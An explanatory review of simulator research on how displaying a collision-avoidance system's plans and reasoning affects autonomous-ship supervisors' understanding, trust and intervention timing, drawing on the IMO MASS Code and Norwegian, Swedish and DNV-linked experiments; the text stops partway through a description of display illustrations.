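# How transparency features affect operators' understanding and intervention timing in autonomous-ship simulators

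## The supervisor's task and the terms used to study it

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can do some or all of its own navigation without a person directly controlling it. One job it can take over from its crew is collision avoidance. Software detects other vessels, works out whether any will come too close, and plans a change of course or speed. A person on board or in a control centre ashore supervises the software and can overrule it. Researchers use ship simulators to study how well people do this job, and whether they do it better when the display shows more of what the software has detected, concluded and planned. Displaying this information is usually called transparency.

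Early ideas about autonomous shipping centred on ships with nobody in charge from hour to hour. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, describes a shift towards supervised and remotely supported operation. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, point out that even a "fully autonomous" ship would have people monitoring it from shore. They distinguish remote control, where the operator handles the ship in real time, from remote supervision, where the operator monitors the ship and steps in only when necessary. Some supervisors stand by until the system prompts them to intervene. Others, whom Zhang and colleagues call backup operators, keep evaluating the situation and decide for themselves whether to take over. Transparency matters most to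 backup operators because they have to notice a bad plan without a prompt from the software that made it.

### One encounter, step by step

Suppose an autonomous cargo ship is heading due north at 12 knots in open water. Another ship, 4 nautical miles east and 4.5 north of it, is heading due west at 9 knots. The autonomous ship detects the other ship on radar and through AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed.

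The software now needs to know how close the two ships will come. The closest point of approach (CPA) is where they will be nearest to each other if neither changes course or speed, and navigators use the same abbreviation for the distance between them at that moment. The time left until then is the TCPA. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, then

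$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad \text{CPA} = |\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\cdot\text{TCPA}|$$

Relative to the autonomous ship, the other ship moves west at 9 knots and south at 12. The TCPA is therefore (4 × 9 + 4.5 × 12) / (9² + 12²) = 90/225 of an hour, or 24 minutes. By then the other ship will be 0.4 miles to the east and 0.3 to the south, so the CPA is half a mile. If the autonomous ship's owner has set a minimum CPA of one mile, the software has a conflict to resolve.

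The COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, determine which ship should move. If two power-driven ships in sight of each other meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). If one is overtaking the other, it keeps clear. If they are crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way and should avoid passing ahead of the other if it can. The other ship, called the "stand-on" vessel, holds its course and speed at least until it becomes clear that the give-way vessel is not acting. In the example, the other ship is to starboard, so the autonomous ship must give way. An immediate 30-degree turn to starboard would take it behind the other ship with a CPA of about 1.4 miles.

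The system alerts the supervisor and displays this plan. The supervisor can let it go ahead or intervene by rejecting it or taking manual control. The notice window is the time between the alert and the start of the manoeuvre. The comprehension time is the time the supervisor needs to understand what the system has concluded and what it is about to do. If the comprehension time is longer than the notice window, the manoeuvre starts before the supervisor knows whether to allow it.

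A longer notice window is not free, though. Suppose the ship holds its course for 12 minutes while the supervisor thinks, and then makes the same 30-degree turn. The CPA is now a little under half a mile, no better than if the ship had never turned at all. Getting back to about 1.4 miles takes a turn of 60 degrees. (These figures ignore the time the ship needs to answer its helm, which makes delay costlier still.)

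Supervising an autonomous ship is a different job from ordinary watchkeeping. A navigator on a conventional bridge judges the risk and chooses the manoeuvre, with the help of radar, AIS and ECDIS, the electronic chart display. A supervisor has to judge a solution that another person or a system has already found. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues made this distinction when they tested prototype displays with experienced navigators. They wanted to hear how the navigators thought the system would solve the conflict, not how they would have solved it themselves. The supervisor's own solution is still the obvious one to compare the plan with, but a plan can differ from it and be safe. Overruling a safe plan has drawbacks, most clearly when the autonomous ship is the stand-on vessel and the officers on the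 other ship are relying on it to hold its course.

### What the rules ask of the supervisor

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted its first code for these ships, the MASS Code, at a committee session held 13–22 May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, because IMO wants member states to gain experience with it first. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January 2032. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), the Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable.

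IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* makes a human master responsible for the ship at all times, whether aboard or ashore. Crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and override it. The override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and immediate. Operators should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and assume control.

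The Code's provision on ample time does not specify a number of minutes. Its provision on transparency in system design is a single sentence, and a longer provision on software calls for explainability in "all decision-making processes" without listing what a screen should show. The Code is deliberately vague because it sets goals and leaves the means to designers and national administrations. Somebody therefore has to find out how much time is ample and which information is sufficient, and simulators are a cheap and safe place to start.

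The Code also seems to leave open how much the supervisor must do in each encounter. The master must approve any change to the voyage plan, but the provision on avoiding collisions contains no approval step. A designer could apparently build a system that waits for consent before every evasive turn, or one that turns unless somebody stops it. A slow or distracted supervisor would delay the manoeuvre in the first system and fail to stop a bad plan in the second.

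### Why watching is harder than it sounds

People still supervise automated systems because designers cannot foresee every situation and because sensors and software fail. But a person who only watches is poorly placed to catch those failures. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a task leaves people with its hardest parts while taking away the practice they need to stay good at them.

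Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, later defined the problem more sharply as the "automation conundrum". In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) restates the conundrum, arguing that the more automation a system has and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they need to. Endsley attributes this to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency, and the loss of engagement from not doing the task oneself. A supervisor who has watched the software handle five hundred crossings correctly has little reason to work through the next one by hand, and skipping that work becomes a habit because it usually does no harm.

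The accident record Endsley cites comes mainly from aviation. One study counted 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly. Another review found that inadequate understanding of the automation and the poor transparency of its behaviour were among the biggest factors in accidents and incidents involving automation. Cockpit emergencies can unfold in seconds, whereas an encounter at sea takes many minutes, but the mechanism does not obviously depend on the vehicle. Under the Code, operators should "always be able and prepared to take over", yet if the conundrum holds, they will become less ready to do so as the system improves.

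Transparency is at best a partial remedy. It directly addresses the poor displays, and it may help with engagement if it gives the supervisor something worth following. It does little for a supervisor who is looking elsewhere. Endsley concedes that people who rely on a system and attend to other things can miss a problem however well the display presents it.

Transparency could also backfire, because every item added to a screen is one more thing to read. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) lay out both sides. More information may take more mental effort to absorb, but a supervisor who can see the system's conclusions is spared the effort of working them out from its behaviour. They describe the hoped-for result as a potential "free lunch", in which the supervisor recovers some of the lost awareness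 without losing the benefits of automation. Which effect is larger probably depends on the design of the display as much as on the amount of information in it, so experiments have to settle the question.

### Transparency and explanation

"Transparent" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. Someone steering a robot remotely may want the technology between them and the robot to disappear, so that they feel as if they are acting on the scene directly. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir call this "seeing-through". The "seeing-into" sense is the one that matters for supervision. Here the designer makes the automation more visible, so that its user can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

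The definition of transparency that researchers repeat most often comes from a US Army laboratory report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It defines transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator comprehend an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. An agent here is software that pursues goals and acts with some independence. Taken literally, the definition makes a display transparent only if people understand it, which is awkward for an experimenter testing whether they do. In practice, experimenters vary what is on the screen, treat that as the transparency, and measure understanding separately.

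Explanation is a narrower term than transparency and means a statement of why the system chose an action. In the crossing example, a line on the chart showing the planned turn and a figure for the predicted passing distance are both forms of transparency. An explanation might read, "Turning to starboard because we must give way to the vessel on our starboard side, and a turn to port could take us ahead of it." Endsley (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, distinguishes the two by time and purpose. Transparency concerns the present and the near future, and helps the supervisor understand the current situation. Explanation mostly concerns the past, and helps the supervisor build a mental model, which is a working idea of how the system behaves that carries over from one encounter to the next.

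The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, makes the same division but distinguishes cases by how much time people have. When time is short, the committee expects people to decide from the real-time display, and explanations to help later by improving their mental models. When there is time to read and think, both the display and the explanations may affect the decision. The report also records a dissenting view that people in demanding settings are too busy to evaluate an AI system in real time at all, and so need transparency beforehand in training or afterwards in a debriefing.

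Encounters at sea fall somewhere in between. Twenty-four minutes is enough time for a supervisor to read two sentences if they are not also watching three other ships. An explanation of a planned turn also only partly fits the "looking back" description, because it comes after the software has chosen the turn but before the ship has moved, while the supervisor can still reject it.

### Situation awareness, and two models of what to show

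Situation awareness is the standard term for knowing what is going on in one's surroundings. Endsley's definition, which the National Academies quote, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future. In the example, level 1 is noticing a ship to the north-east that is heading west at 9 knots. Level 2 is recognising this as a crossing with a risk of collision, in which one's own ship must give way. Level 3 is predicting where both ships will be in 20 minutes, with and without the turn. The MASS Code defines situational awareness in almost the same words.

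A supervisor needs to be aware of more than the traffic. Endsley distinguishes awareness of the task and its surroundings, of the automated agent, and of how the work is divided between human and machine. A supervisor looking at the radar may know about every vessel within ten miles but not know that the software has failed to register one of them, a small fishing boat. Researchers who asked only about the traffic would score that supervisor as fully aware.

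Two models have shaped what designers put on the screen. Chen and colleagues' situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model starts from the operator's questions. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and trying to achieve, including its current plan. Level 2 covers its reasoning, and level 3 covers what the operator should expect to happen. Designers who use the model often add the agent's uncertainty about its predictions.

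Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the other model in 2000. It divides what an automated system does into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. The stages help sort failures. Software that never registers the fishing boat has failed at acquisition, while software that registers the boat but mistakes a crossing for an overtaking has failed at analysis. The supervisor needs to see different information in each case. Van de Merwe and colleagues used these stages to sort a ship's transparency information into layers that a designer can switch on or off. The MASS Code similarly defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action.

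The numbering is easy to confuse across the three frameworks. A planned turn belongs to level 1 of SAT, to the third stage of the Parasuraman model, and, for the supervisor who wants to know where the ship will be, to level 3 of situation awareness. Researchers have also applied SAT in different ways, as van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir note from earlier reviews, so "level 2 transparency" may refer to different information in different experiments. It is therefore safer to check what each experiment showed on the screen than to rely on the level number.

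### Trust, reliance and what the experiments measure

Trust is an attitude, which John Lee and Katrina See described in 2004 as a person's belief that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the system in control or following its advice. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, a supervisor watching four ships may leave a system they do not much trust running because they have no time to intervene, while one who trusts the system completely may take over because company rules require it in narrow waters. Experimenters usually measure trust with a questionnaire, whereas they can observe reliance in what the person does.

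A supervisor needs calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. For example, software might plan well in 99 of 100 open-water crossings but in only 70 of 100 encounters with a fishing fleet. A supervisor who trusts it equally in both, at a level that matches its average reliability, trusts it too little in open water and too much near the fleet. Too much trust leads to misuse, where the supervisor leaves a bad plan alone, and too little leads to disuse, where the supervisor rejects good plans.

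Lee and See also described three ways trust forms, and the National Academies committee applied their account to explanations. Emotional trust tends to form when something makes a person feel safe and rewarded. Analogical trust forms when a system behaves or communicates in a way the user associates with competent people. Analytic trust comes from following the reasoning, and it is the only kind that depends on whether the reasoning is sound. An explanation in fluent navigator's English can therefore gain credibility from its vocabulary alone, whether the plan is good or bad.

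The simulator experiments measure three outcomes. Understanding is whether supervisors know what the system has detected, what it has concluded and what it will do. Experimenters can test this by asking questions during or after an encounter. Timing is how soon supervisors grasp the situation and how soon they step in, measured in seconds from the alert or by the TCPA remaining. Consistency of reliance is whether supervisors let good plans run and stop bad ones across encounters. Describing it requires both sensitivity, the share of needed interventions that supervisors made, and specificity, the share of unneeded interventions that they avoided. Both are necessary because a supervisor who takes over every time has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

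The three do not necessarily change together. A more detailed display may improve understanding but take longer to read. A supervisor may take over sooner because the display made a fault obvious, or because it was so cluttered that steering by hand felt safer. The time of the takeover does not distinguish these cases, and an early takeover is an improvement only if the autonomous system's plan was bad.

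## Seeing only the planned route: 56 bridge-simulator runs

The planned route is the least that a collision avoidance system can usefully show its supervisor. A research group in Norway gave seven deck-officer students a display that showed only this route and recorded when they took over from the system. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) describes the set-up and what the students said afterwards. Each student, or "candidate", had at least two years of experience at sea. All seven went through the same eight traffic scenarios, for a total of 56 runs.

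The researchers told the candidates that they were in charge of eight ships from a remote operation centre. They knew where the ships were but could not follow each one in detail. When a ship needed attention, the system raised a red flag and the candidate went to its bridge, a simulator with radar, autopilot, manual controls and two ECDIS screens. The candidates therefore arrived knowing little about the traffic. Unlike backup operators, they did not have to notice trouble on their own.

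The ship was an 80-metre container vessel in Storfjorden, a Norwegian fjord three to four nautical miles wide at that point, where ferries leave every half hour. The researchers picked challenging scenarios from records of 1,010 real ferry crossings. One ECDIS showed the original route and the proposed deviation, drawn as a dotted red line through a series of waypoints. In some scenarios, the system instead proposed holding course and speed. Other ships appeared as AIS symbols. The screen didn't show which of them the system had taken into account, which rule it was applying or how it predicted they would move. The autopilot would carry out the plan one to two minutes after the alert unless the candidate took over.

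The researchers chose this short notice window because an earlier alert would depend on a longer traffic forecast, which would mean more false alarms and more missed conflicts. They accepted that a minute or two might be too short for adequate situation awareness, but thought it realistic for an operator with several ships to look after.

An experienced navigator, not collision avoidance software, had planned each manoeuvre shown by the red line in advance, and the candidates did not know this. Every candidate judged the same plan in the same traffic, so their decisions can be compared directly. In an ordinary navigation test, two people who start from the same position can be in quite different traffic a few minutes later because they steered differently. However, the "system" had no reasoning of its own for anyone to understand, and a navigator inventing flawed plans may not make the same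 mistakes as software.

### Who decides that a plan is bad

The COLREGs alone are not enough to score a takeover as right or wrong, because they leave room for judgement. A small change of course, for instance, may be desirable without being necessary. The researchers therefore had three experts assess each scenario independently, with all the relevant information and the ability to do things like replay the encounter. If the experts disagreed about whether the supervisor should intervene, the scenario was not to be used.

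Unanimity makes the answer key more credible, but it also excludes encounters on which competent navigators differ, which are presumably the hardest for a supervisor. Experts who watched the replay of an encounter to its end also knew what the other ships would do, whereas the candidates had to guess.

The researchers describe some of the bad plans as dangerous, but according to Madsen and colleagues, none would have led to a collision. Intervention was "needed" in the sense that better solutions existed and the candidates should preferably have chosen one. Letting a bad plan through meant accepting an inferior manoeuvre, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a plan that would cause a collision.

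### Scoring the takeovers

Each run could end in one of four ways. A true positive (TP) is a needed intervention made in time, and a false negative (FN) is one that the candidate made too late or not at all. A false positive (FP) is an unneeded intervention. A true negative (TN) is a good plan that the candidate left alone. Three scores follow:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

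$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

Across the 56 runs, the number of true positives equalled the number of true negatives, and the number of false positives equalled the number of false negatives. Every run with a bad plan counts as a true positive or a false negative, and every run with a good plan counts as a true negative or a false positive, so 28 runs had bad plans and 28 had good ones. That is four bad plans and four good ones for each of the seven candidates. Madsen and colleagues confirm that the advice was sub-optimal in four of the eight scenarios.

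The equalities also make the three overall scores identical and imply that true positives and false positives add up to 28. Leaving aside any takeovers that came too late, the candidates as a group intervened exactly as often as the experts thought they should, but not always in the right scenarios. A company that monitored only the rate of takeovers would have missed these errors.

The individual records are less reassuring. Candidate 1 intervened in seven of the eight scenarios and had a sensitivity of 1, so they took over for all four bad plans and three of the four good ones. Their specificity was 0.25 (1/4) and their accuracy was 0.625 (5/8). Candidate 4 intervened only twice. At least one of those interventions was correct, because all seven candidates took over in scenario 8, where the experts agreed that they should. Candidate 4's scores depend on whether the other intervention was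 also correct, but either way, at least two of the four bad plans went ahead.

| Supervisor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes over | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Never takes over | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Candidate 1 (seven takeovers) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Candidate 4, if both takeovers were needed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Candidate 4, if only one was needed | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

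Candidate 1 did one run better than someone who takes over every time without looking at the screen. Candidate 4 did either two runs better than someone who never takes over, or no better.

Which of them is the better supervisor depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The researchers suggest that sensitivity is perhaps the more important score, which favours candidate 1. But someone who oversees eight ships and takes over at seven out of eight alerts is mostly steering them by hand, one after another. Candidate 7 had the highest accuracy, with both high sensitivity and high specificity, so the display did not force a trade-off between the two. All seven candidates saw the same information, and some of the spread in their scores may be response bias, a general readiness to step in or hold back. The even split between good and bad plans also matters, because no owner would deploy software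 that was wrong half the time.

### When the route stops explaining itself

In a simple encounter, the supervisor can infer most of the system's reasoning from the planned route. If the only other ship is approaching from starboard and the red line turns to starboard to pass behind it, the system must have detected the ship, classified the situation as one where it has to give way, and chosen to do so by turning. A supervisor could read a planned speed change in the same way. The researchers concluded that candidates supervised well in encounters like this.

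The inference works because only one ship could have prompted the turn. With more ships nearby, different reasoning can produce the same red line, and some of that reasoning is wrong. For example, the system might be turning for one ship without having detected another. Five of the seven candidates told Madsen and colleagues that suggestions were much harder to understand when the system had to account for more than one ship.

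Almost all of them mentioned the same scenario, in which two ships approached from starboard. The candidates thought the system was proposing to turn to port and pass ahead of both. The planned route actually went behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second.

This is an easy mistake to make with a line on a chart, because the line shows where the ship will go but not when. Suppose the planned route crosses another ship's track three miles ahead, which the autonomous ship will reach in 15 minutes at 12 knots. If the other ship is doing 15 knots and is three miles from the crossing point, it arrives in 12 minutes and the autonomous ship passes behind it. If it is four and a half miles away, it arrives in 18 minutes and the autonomous ship passes ahead. The red line is the same in both cases, so the supervisor has to work out the timing for each ship in their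 head, within a minute or two.

The plan in this scenario was one of the four sub-optimal ones, so a candidate who took over because the ship seemed about to pass ahead of both others would have earned a true positive for a mistaken reason. Sensitivity therefore does not measure whether a candidate understood why an intervention was needed.

Candidates did worst in Scenario 5, where five of the seven took over although the experts had judged the plan acceptable, for an accuracy of 2/7, or 0.29. Their mistake is partly understandable, because a ferry that was the stand-on vessel gave way to a larger cruise ship. Anyone who expected the ferry to follow the rules would have misjudged how the traffic would develop, and the chart showed only the autonomous ship's own route, not what other vessels would do.

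In two of the five takeovers, the candidate's own manoeuvre led to a close-quarters situation, meaning that ships came too near each other for safety. It emerged in the interviews that neither candidate had noticed, and both believed they had understood the situation and acted adequately. An intervention replaces the system's plan with the supervisor's, and because nothing in this set-up checked the supervisor's plan, an unneeded takeover could make a safe passage less safe, as it did in these two runs.

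### Feeling that one understands

After the eight scenarios, the candidates rated the system by marking lines that ran, for example, from "very bad" to "very good", and Madsen and colleagues converted each mark to a percentage. Ratings of how easy it was to understand how the system arrived at its suggestions averaged 59% and ranged from 21% to 78%. In the interviews, the candidates said that a solution was often self-explanatory once they had looked at the traffic and consulted the COLREGs.

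The researchers found no clear sign that people who felt they understood the system intervened less or chose better when to intervene. They took this to suggest that people may find it hard to recognise when to trust such a system and when to overrule it. With seven people, only a very strong correlation would stand out from chance, so the data can't support much more than that. But the finding fits with scenario 5, where two candidates were sure of a picture of the traffic that was wrong. It also fits with two candidates saying, when asked, that none of the suggestions had been misleading, although four of those they saw were sub-optimal.

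The candidates' trust ratings varied as much as their behaviour. All seven saw the same eight plans, but their ratings of the system's reliability ranged from 19% to 98%, with an average of 61%. They gave these ratings by marking a line between "very bad" and "very good", which doesn't measure how often they thought the system was right. The average therefore can't be compared with the four good plans out of eight to show that the group trusted the system slightly too much. When asked how comfortable they would be relying on the system for critical decisions, the candidates gave a lower average rating of 44%.

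If both published accounts of the experiment number the candidates in the same way, two candidates with similar trust in the system relied on it to different degrees. Candidate 1 rated its trustworthiness at 66% and took over seven times, while candidate 4 rated it at 70% and took over twice. A questionnaire alone would not have revealed this difference. Candidate 7, the most accurate of the seven, was the least comfortable relying on the system for critical decisions, at 16%, but one person's scepticism doesn't prove that scepticism helps.

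### Taking over in order to agree

Many interventions came early, the fastest 15 seconds after the alert. The researchers thought distrust might explain some of them, but it does not explain them all. Several candidates who intervened unnecessarily said they had wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. Two also complained in the questionnaire that the system should have started its manoeuvres sooner.

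Acting early is sound seamanship because the COLREGs call for avoiding action in ample time. At 12 knots a ship covers 0.4 miles in two minutes, a noticeable distance in a fjord three or four miles wide. Once a supervisor had finished thinking, the notice window was just a delay, which they could end only by taking manual control.

A candidate who approved of a good plan but steered it by hand a minute early was scored as a false positive, just like one who rejected the plan. Specificity therefore understates how well the candidates judged the good plans, though it is unclear by how much. The researchers suggest giving users a way to communicate with the system so that it can carry out an approved plan promptly. An "execute now" button would do this, and it would also improve the experiment by distinguishing candidates who wanted the same manoeuvre sooner from those who wanted a different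 one.

### Navigators advised by a working system

A navigator drew the Norwegian routes by hand, so people might respond differently to plans generated by software. A Swedish team tested Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a decision support system from the marine technology company Wärtsilä, with 19 navigators. Seven were final-year students, and the rest included ship's officers, pilots and instructors. *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports the interviews, and *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) compares the navigators' plans with AIM's.

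Here the navigators steered the ships themselves, and AIM only advised them. Each scenario lasted about 25 minutes and involved three ships, with a participant on each bridge. There were 30 individual trials without AIM and 33 with it. AIM drew a suggested change of course or speed on a screen and offered alternatives. Its "play ahead" function simulated the outcome of a manoeuvre, assuming that the other ships would hold their course and speed.

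Before each run, the navigators wrote down what they planned to do. Weber and colleagues compared 55 of these plans with AIM's primary suggestion, the manoeuvre the ship would have carried out had it been autonomous. Seventeen plans were virtually the same as AIM's, and 23 were the same type of manoeuvre but possibly later and larger, so 40 of the 55 plans (72.7%) agreed with AIM's suggestion. The report is inconsistent about whether the navigators could already see AIM's suggestions when they wrote their plans, so the suggestions may have caused some of the agreement.

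In the other 15 cases, AIM's primary suggestion had little or nothing in common with the navigator's own plan. A supervisor who judged each suggestion by whether they would have done the same would have objected to about one in four, in encounters with only three ships and perfect weather. Only some of those objections would have been reasonable. In one scenario, AIM proposed a turn to port for a head-on meeting, where the COLREGs prescribe starboard. But the other ship was still 12 miles away, and the turn took the navigator's ship clear of both the land and a slower vessel ahead. Weber and colleagues think the turn might count as good seamanship, though only one participant had considered it.

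The navigators were worse at anticipating other ships. They wrote down what they expected the other two ships to do, without seeing the AIM screens on those bridges. Their expectations matched AIM's primary suggestion for the other ship in 56 of 110 cases (51%). They were trying to predict human colleagues rather than AIM, so this is only a rough indication of how well people would predict AIM without a displayed plan. It still suggests that showing even the route alone is useful.

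AIM probably changed what some navigators did. The researchers classified 29 runs and judged that AIM had likely influenced the navigator in 11 of them, because the navigator dropped the original plan and followed AIM's suggestion. They found no influence in 16 runs and could not rule it out in the other two. The classification does not show whether the navigators were right to change their plans.

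The interviews suggest what such changes depended on. When a suggestion matched the navigator's own plan, it felt like confirmation, and one participant compared AIM to a "buddy". When AIM disagreed early in a scenario, navigators tended to dismiss it, and some called it potentially dangerous. Aylward and colleagues found that navigators seemed more tolerant of later disagreement if AIM had agreed with them at first. That is a worrying way for a supervisor to form trust, because early agreement in an easy phase of an encounter is weak evidence that the system will handle the difficult phase well.

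Navigators also misread AIM in ways that recall the two-ship scenario in Norway. When a ship should stand on, AIM still displayed an avoiding manoeuvre, and some participants did not understand why. The suggestion was to hold course and speed for at least 15 minutes and turn only if the other ships had failed to act. Others mistook a 360-degree turn among the alternatives for an ordinary option because AIM did not label it as an emergency measure. In both cases, AIM displayed the manoeuvre correctly but did not show when it would be appropriate.

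### What the navigators wanted to see

Participants in both countries asked for more information. In Sweden, several called AIM a "black box" that they would hesitate to trust. They wanted to know how and why it generated its suggestions, although they knew that too much information could overload them. The Swedish participants valued the play-ahead feature most. The Norwegian candidates had no such function, and all seven asked for one. Four wanted to know which COLREGs rule the system was applying and why it classed the manoeuvre as correct. Three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted a ranked list of alternatives.

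These requests are reasonable, but they don't show that the additions would work. Neither experiment varied transparency. Every Norwegian candidate saw the same chart with the same red line. The Swedish team compared navigation with and without AIM, which varied whether people got advice, not how much of the reasoning behind it they could see. The 56 runs show how supervisors performed with a minimal display, but not whether the same people would have done better with a richer one.

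The Norwegian researchers proposed testing this directly by running each scenario in two versions. Both would show the same planned route, but one would also mark the ships that the system had taken into account. In some scenarios, the system would be unaware of a relevant ship. The difference in accuracy between the two versions would measure how much the extra information helped. The researchers also suggested a similar comparison for a fast-forward view of how the system expected the encounter to unfold. Members of the group later tested added layers of information in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024).

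## Four levels of displayed reasoning: an experiment with 34 navigators

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) did vary the display's transparency, testing four levels with 34 navigators. The experiment was the last step in a PhD project by Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at DNV, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships. The project began with a review of similar experiments in other fields.

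### What experiments in other fields had found

For the review, van de Merwe and colleagues looked for experimental studies of safety-critical work that compared more and less transparent automation. They screened 1,575 papers published between 2000 and the start of 2021, and 17 met their criteria. Nine of these were about military tasks, such as directing drones, and none was about ships. The effects of transparency depended on the participants' task.

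| Participants' task | Studies | Performance | Mental workload | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the system's proposals | 6 | Better at telling good proposals from bad in three, no better in one | No change | Shorter in two, longer in one, unchanged in one |
| Supervise the system and step in | 5 | Often better | Often lower, higher in one | Often shorter |
| Only watch the system | 6 | No benefit in the one study that measured it | Mixed | No change in that study |

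A ship's supervisor could have either of the first two tasks, depending on whether the system waits for consent before each manoeuvre. The results for both were fairly encouraging.

The exception most relevant to ships comes from the nuclear industry. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments in which licensed operators controlled a simulated power plant. In two, the automation operated individual components, and making its activity visible helped operators respond faster when something went wrong and made the work feel less demanding. In the other experiment, an automated agent carried out whole procedures, such as starting the plant from cold, and separate displays showed what it was doing. These benefits did not appear, and operators became worse at noticing when the plant was not behaving as it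 should.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent at the same time and that the separate displays drew their attention away. Collision avoidance software is more like the agent that ran whole procedures than a controller for one pump, and its supervisor also has to watch two things, the software and the traffic. That is a reason to put information about the software on the radar screen the supervisor already uses.

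The evidence behind the table is uneven. Twelve of the 17 studies recruited people who were not experts in the work, usually students or local residents, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. In one study, transparency improved scores on the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which interrupts a simulation to ask factual questions about it, but not on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, in which people rate their own awareness. The reviewers think self-ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

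The papers also reported their statistics so differently that the reviewers could not average the results. Rajabiyazdi did combine ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, but could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. A designer therefore can't assume that a more transparent display will be better. Some transparent displays may still help while others distract, since an average can hide such differences.

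All 17 studies added information cumulatively, so the most transparent display contained everything on the simpler ones and more. This makes it hard to tell which information helped. If a display adds the system's reasoning and its forecasts together, either could account for an improvement. People might also respond more slowly because there is more to read. Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that researchers should next find out which types of information are worth showing.

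### From navigators' decisions to layers on a screen

The review was not enough to determine what a ship's screen should show, so the team needed a list of what a supervisor of collision avoidance has to know. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), describes how they compiled it from the COLREGs and from observing and interviewing 11 navigators. They used goal-directed task analysis, which starts from a goal such as passing other ships safely. The analyst breaks the goal down into the decisions a navigator has to make and identifies the information each one needs. For example, a navigator needs to know the CPA and TCPA to decide whether there is a risk of collision.

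The task analysis identified the information but not how much of it to show, or when. To avoid overloading the supervisor or leaving gaps in the system's displayed reasoning, van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the information into layers using the four-stage model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. A talk by van de Merwe (2023), *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, describes the stages for collision avoidance as detecting objects, assessing the risk, planning actions and carrying them out.

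The software works through these stages in that order, but the display layers start near the end. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe and colleagues defined the minimum display as the system's decisions and planned action, with its reasoning in additional layers. They argued that supervisors first want to know whether the system can avoid a collision at all, and only then need to know how it reached its plan. The analysis behind the plan therefore comes next, followed by the data used in that analysis. Carrying out the manoeuvre has no layer of its own because the system processes no further information at that stage.

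This order suits a supervisor who is short of time, but a designer who wants a simpler screen will probably start by removing the last layer, which shows what the system has detected. Without it, a supervisor may be unable to tell that the system has missed a small boat that does not yet affect the plan.

Five navigators helped develop the interface. In one workshop, two navigators, with 5 and 19 years of experience, talked through five encounters, including one where their ship had to slow down instead of turning and one where it overtook another ship near a harbour. The team changed the displays in response to their comments. A workshop with two people can reveal a confusing symbol, but it can't show how quickly navigators in general would read the screen.

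### The same encounter with more on the screen

The team's illustrations show a head-on meeting on a radar screen, with the autonomous ship in the centre. In the simplest version, a line shows the ship's planned track, and the letters "GW" mean that the ship intends to give way. A panel on the left lists the current and next actions, including the speed. The supervisor can see that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard.

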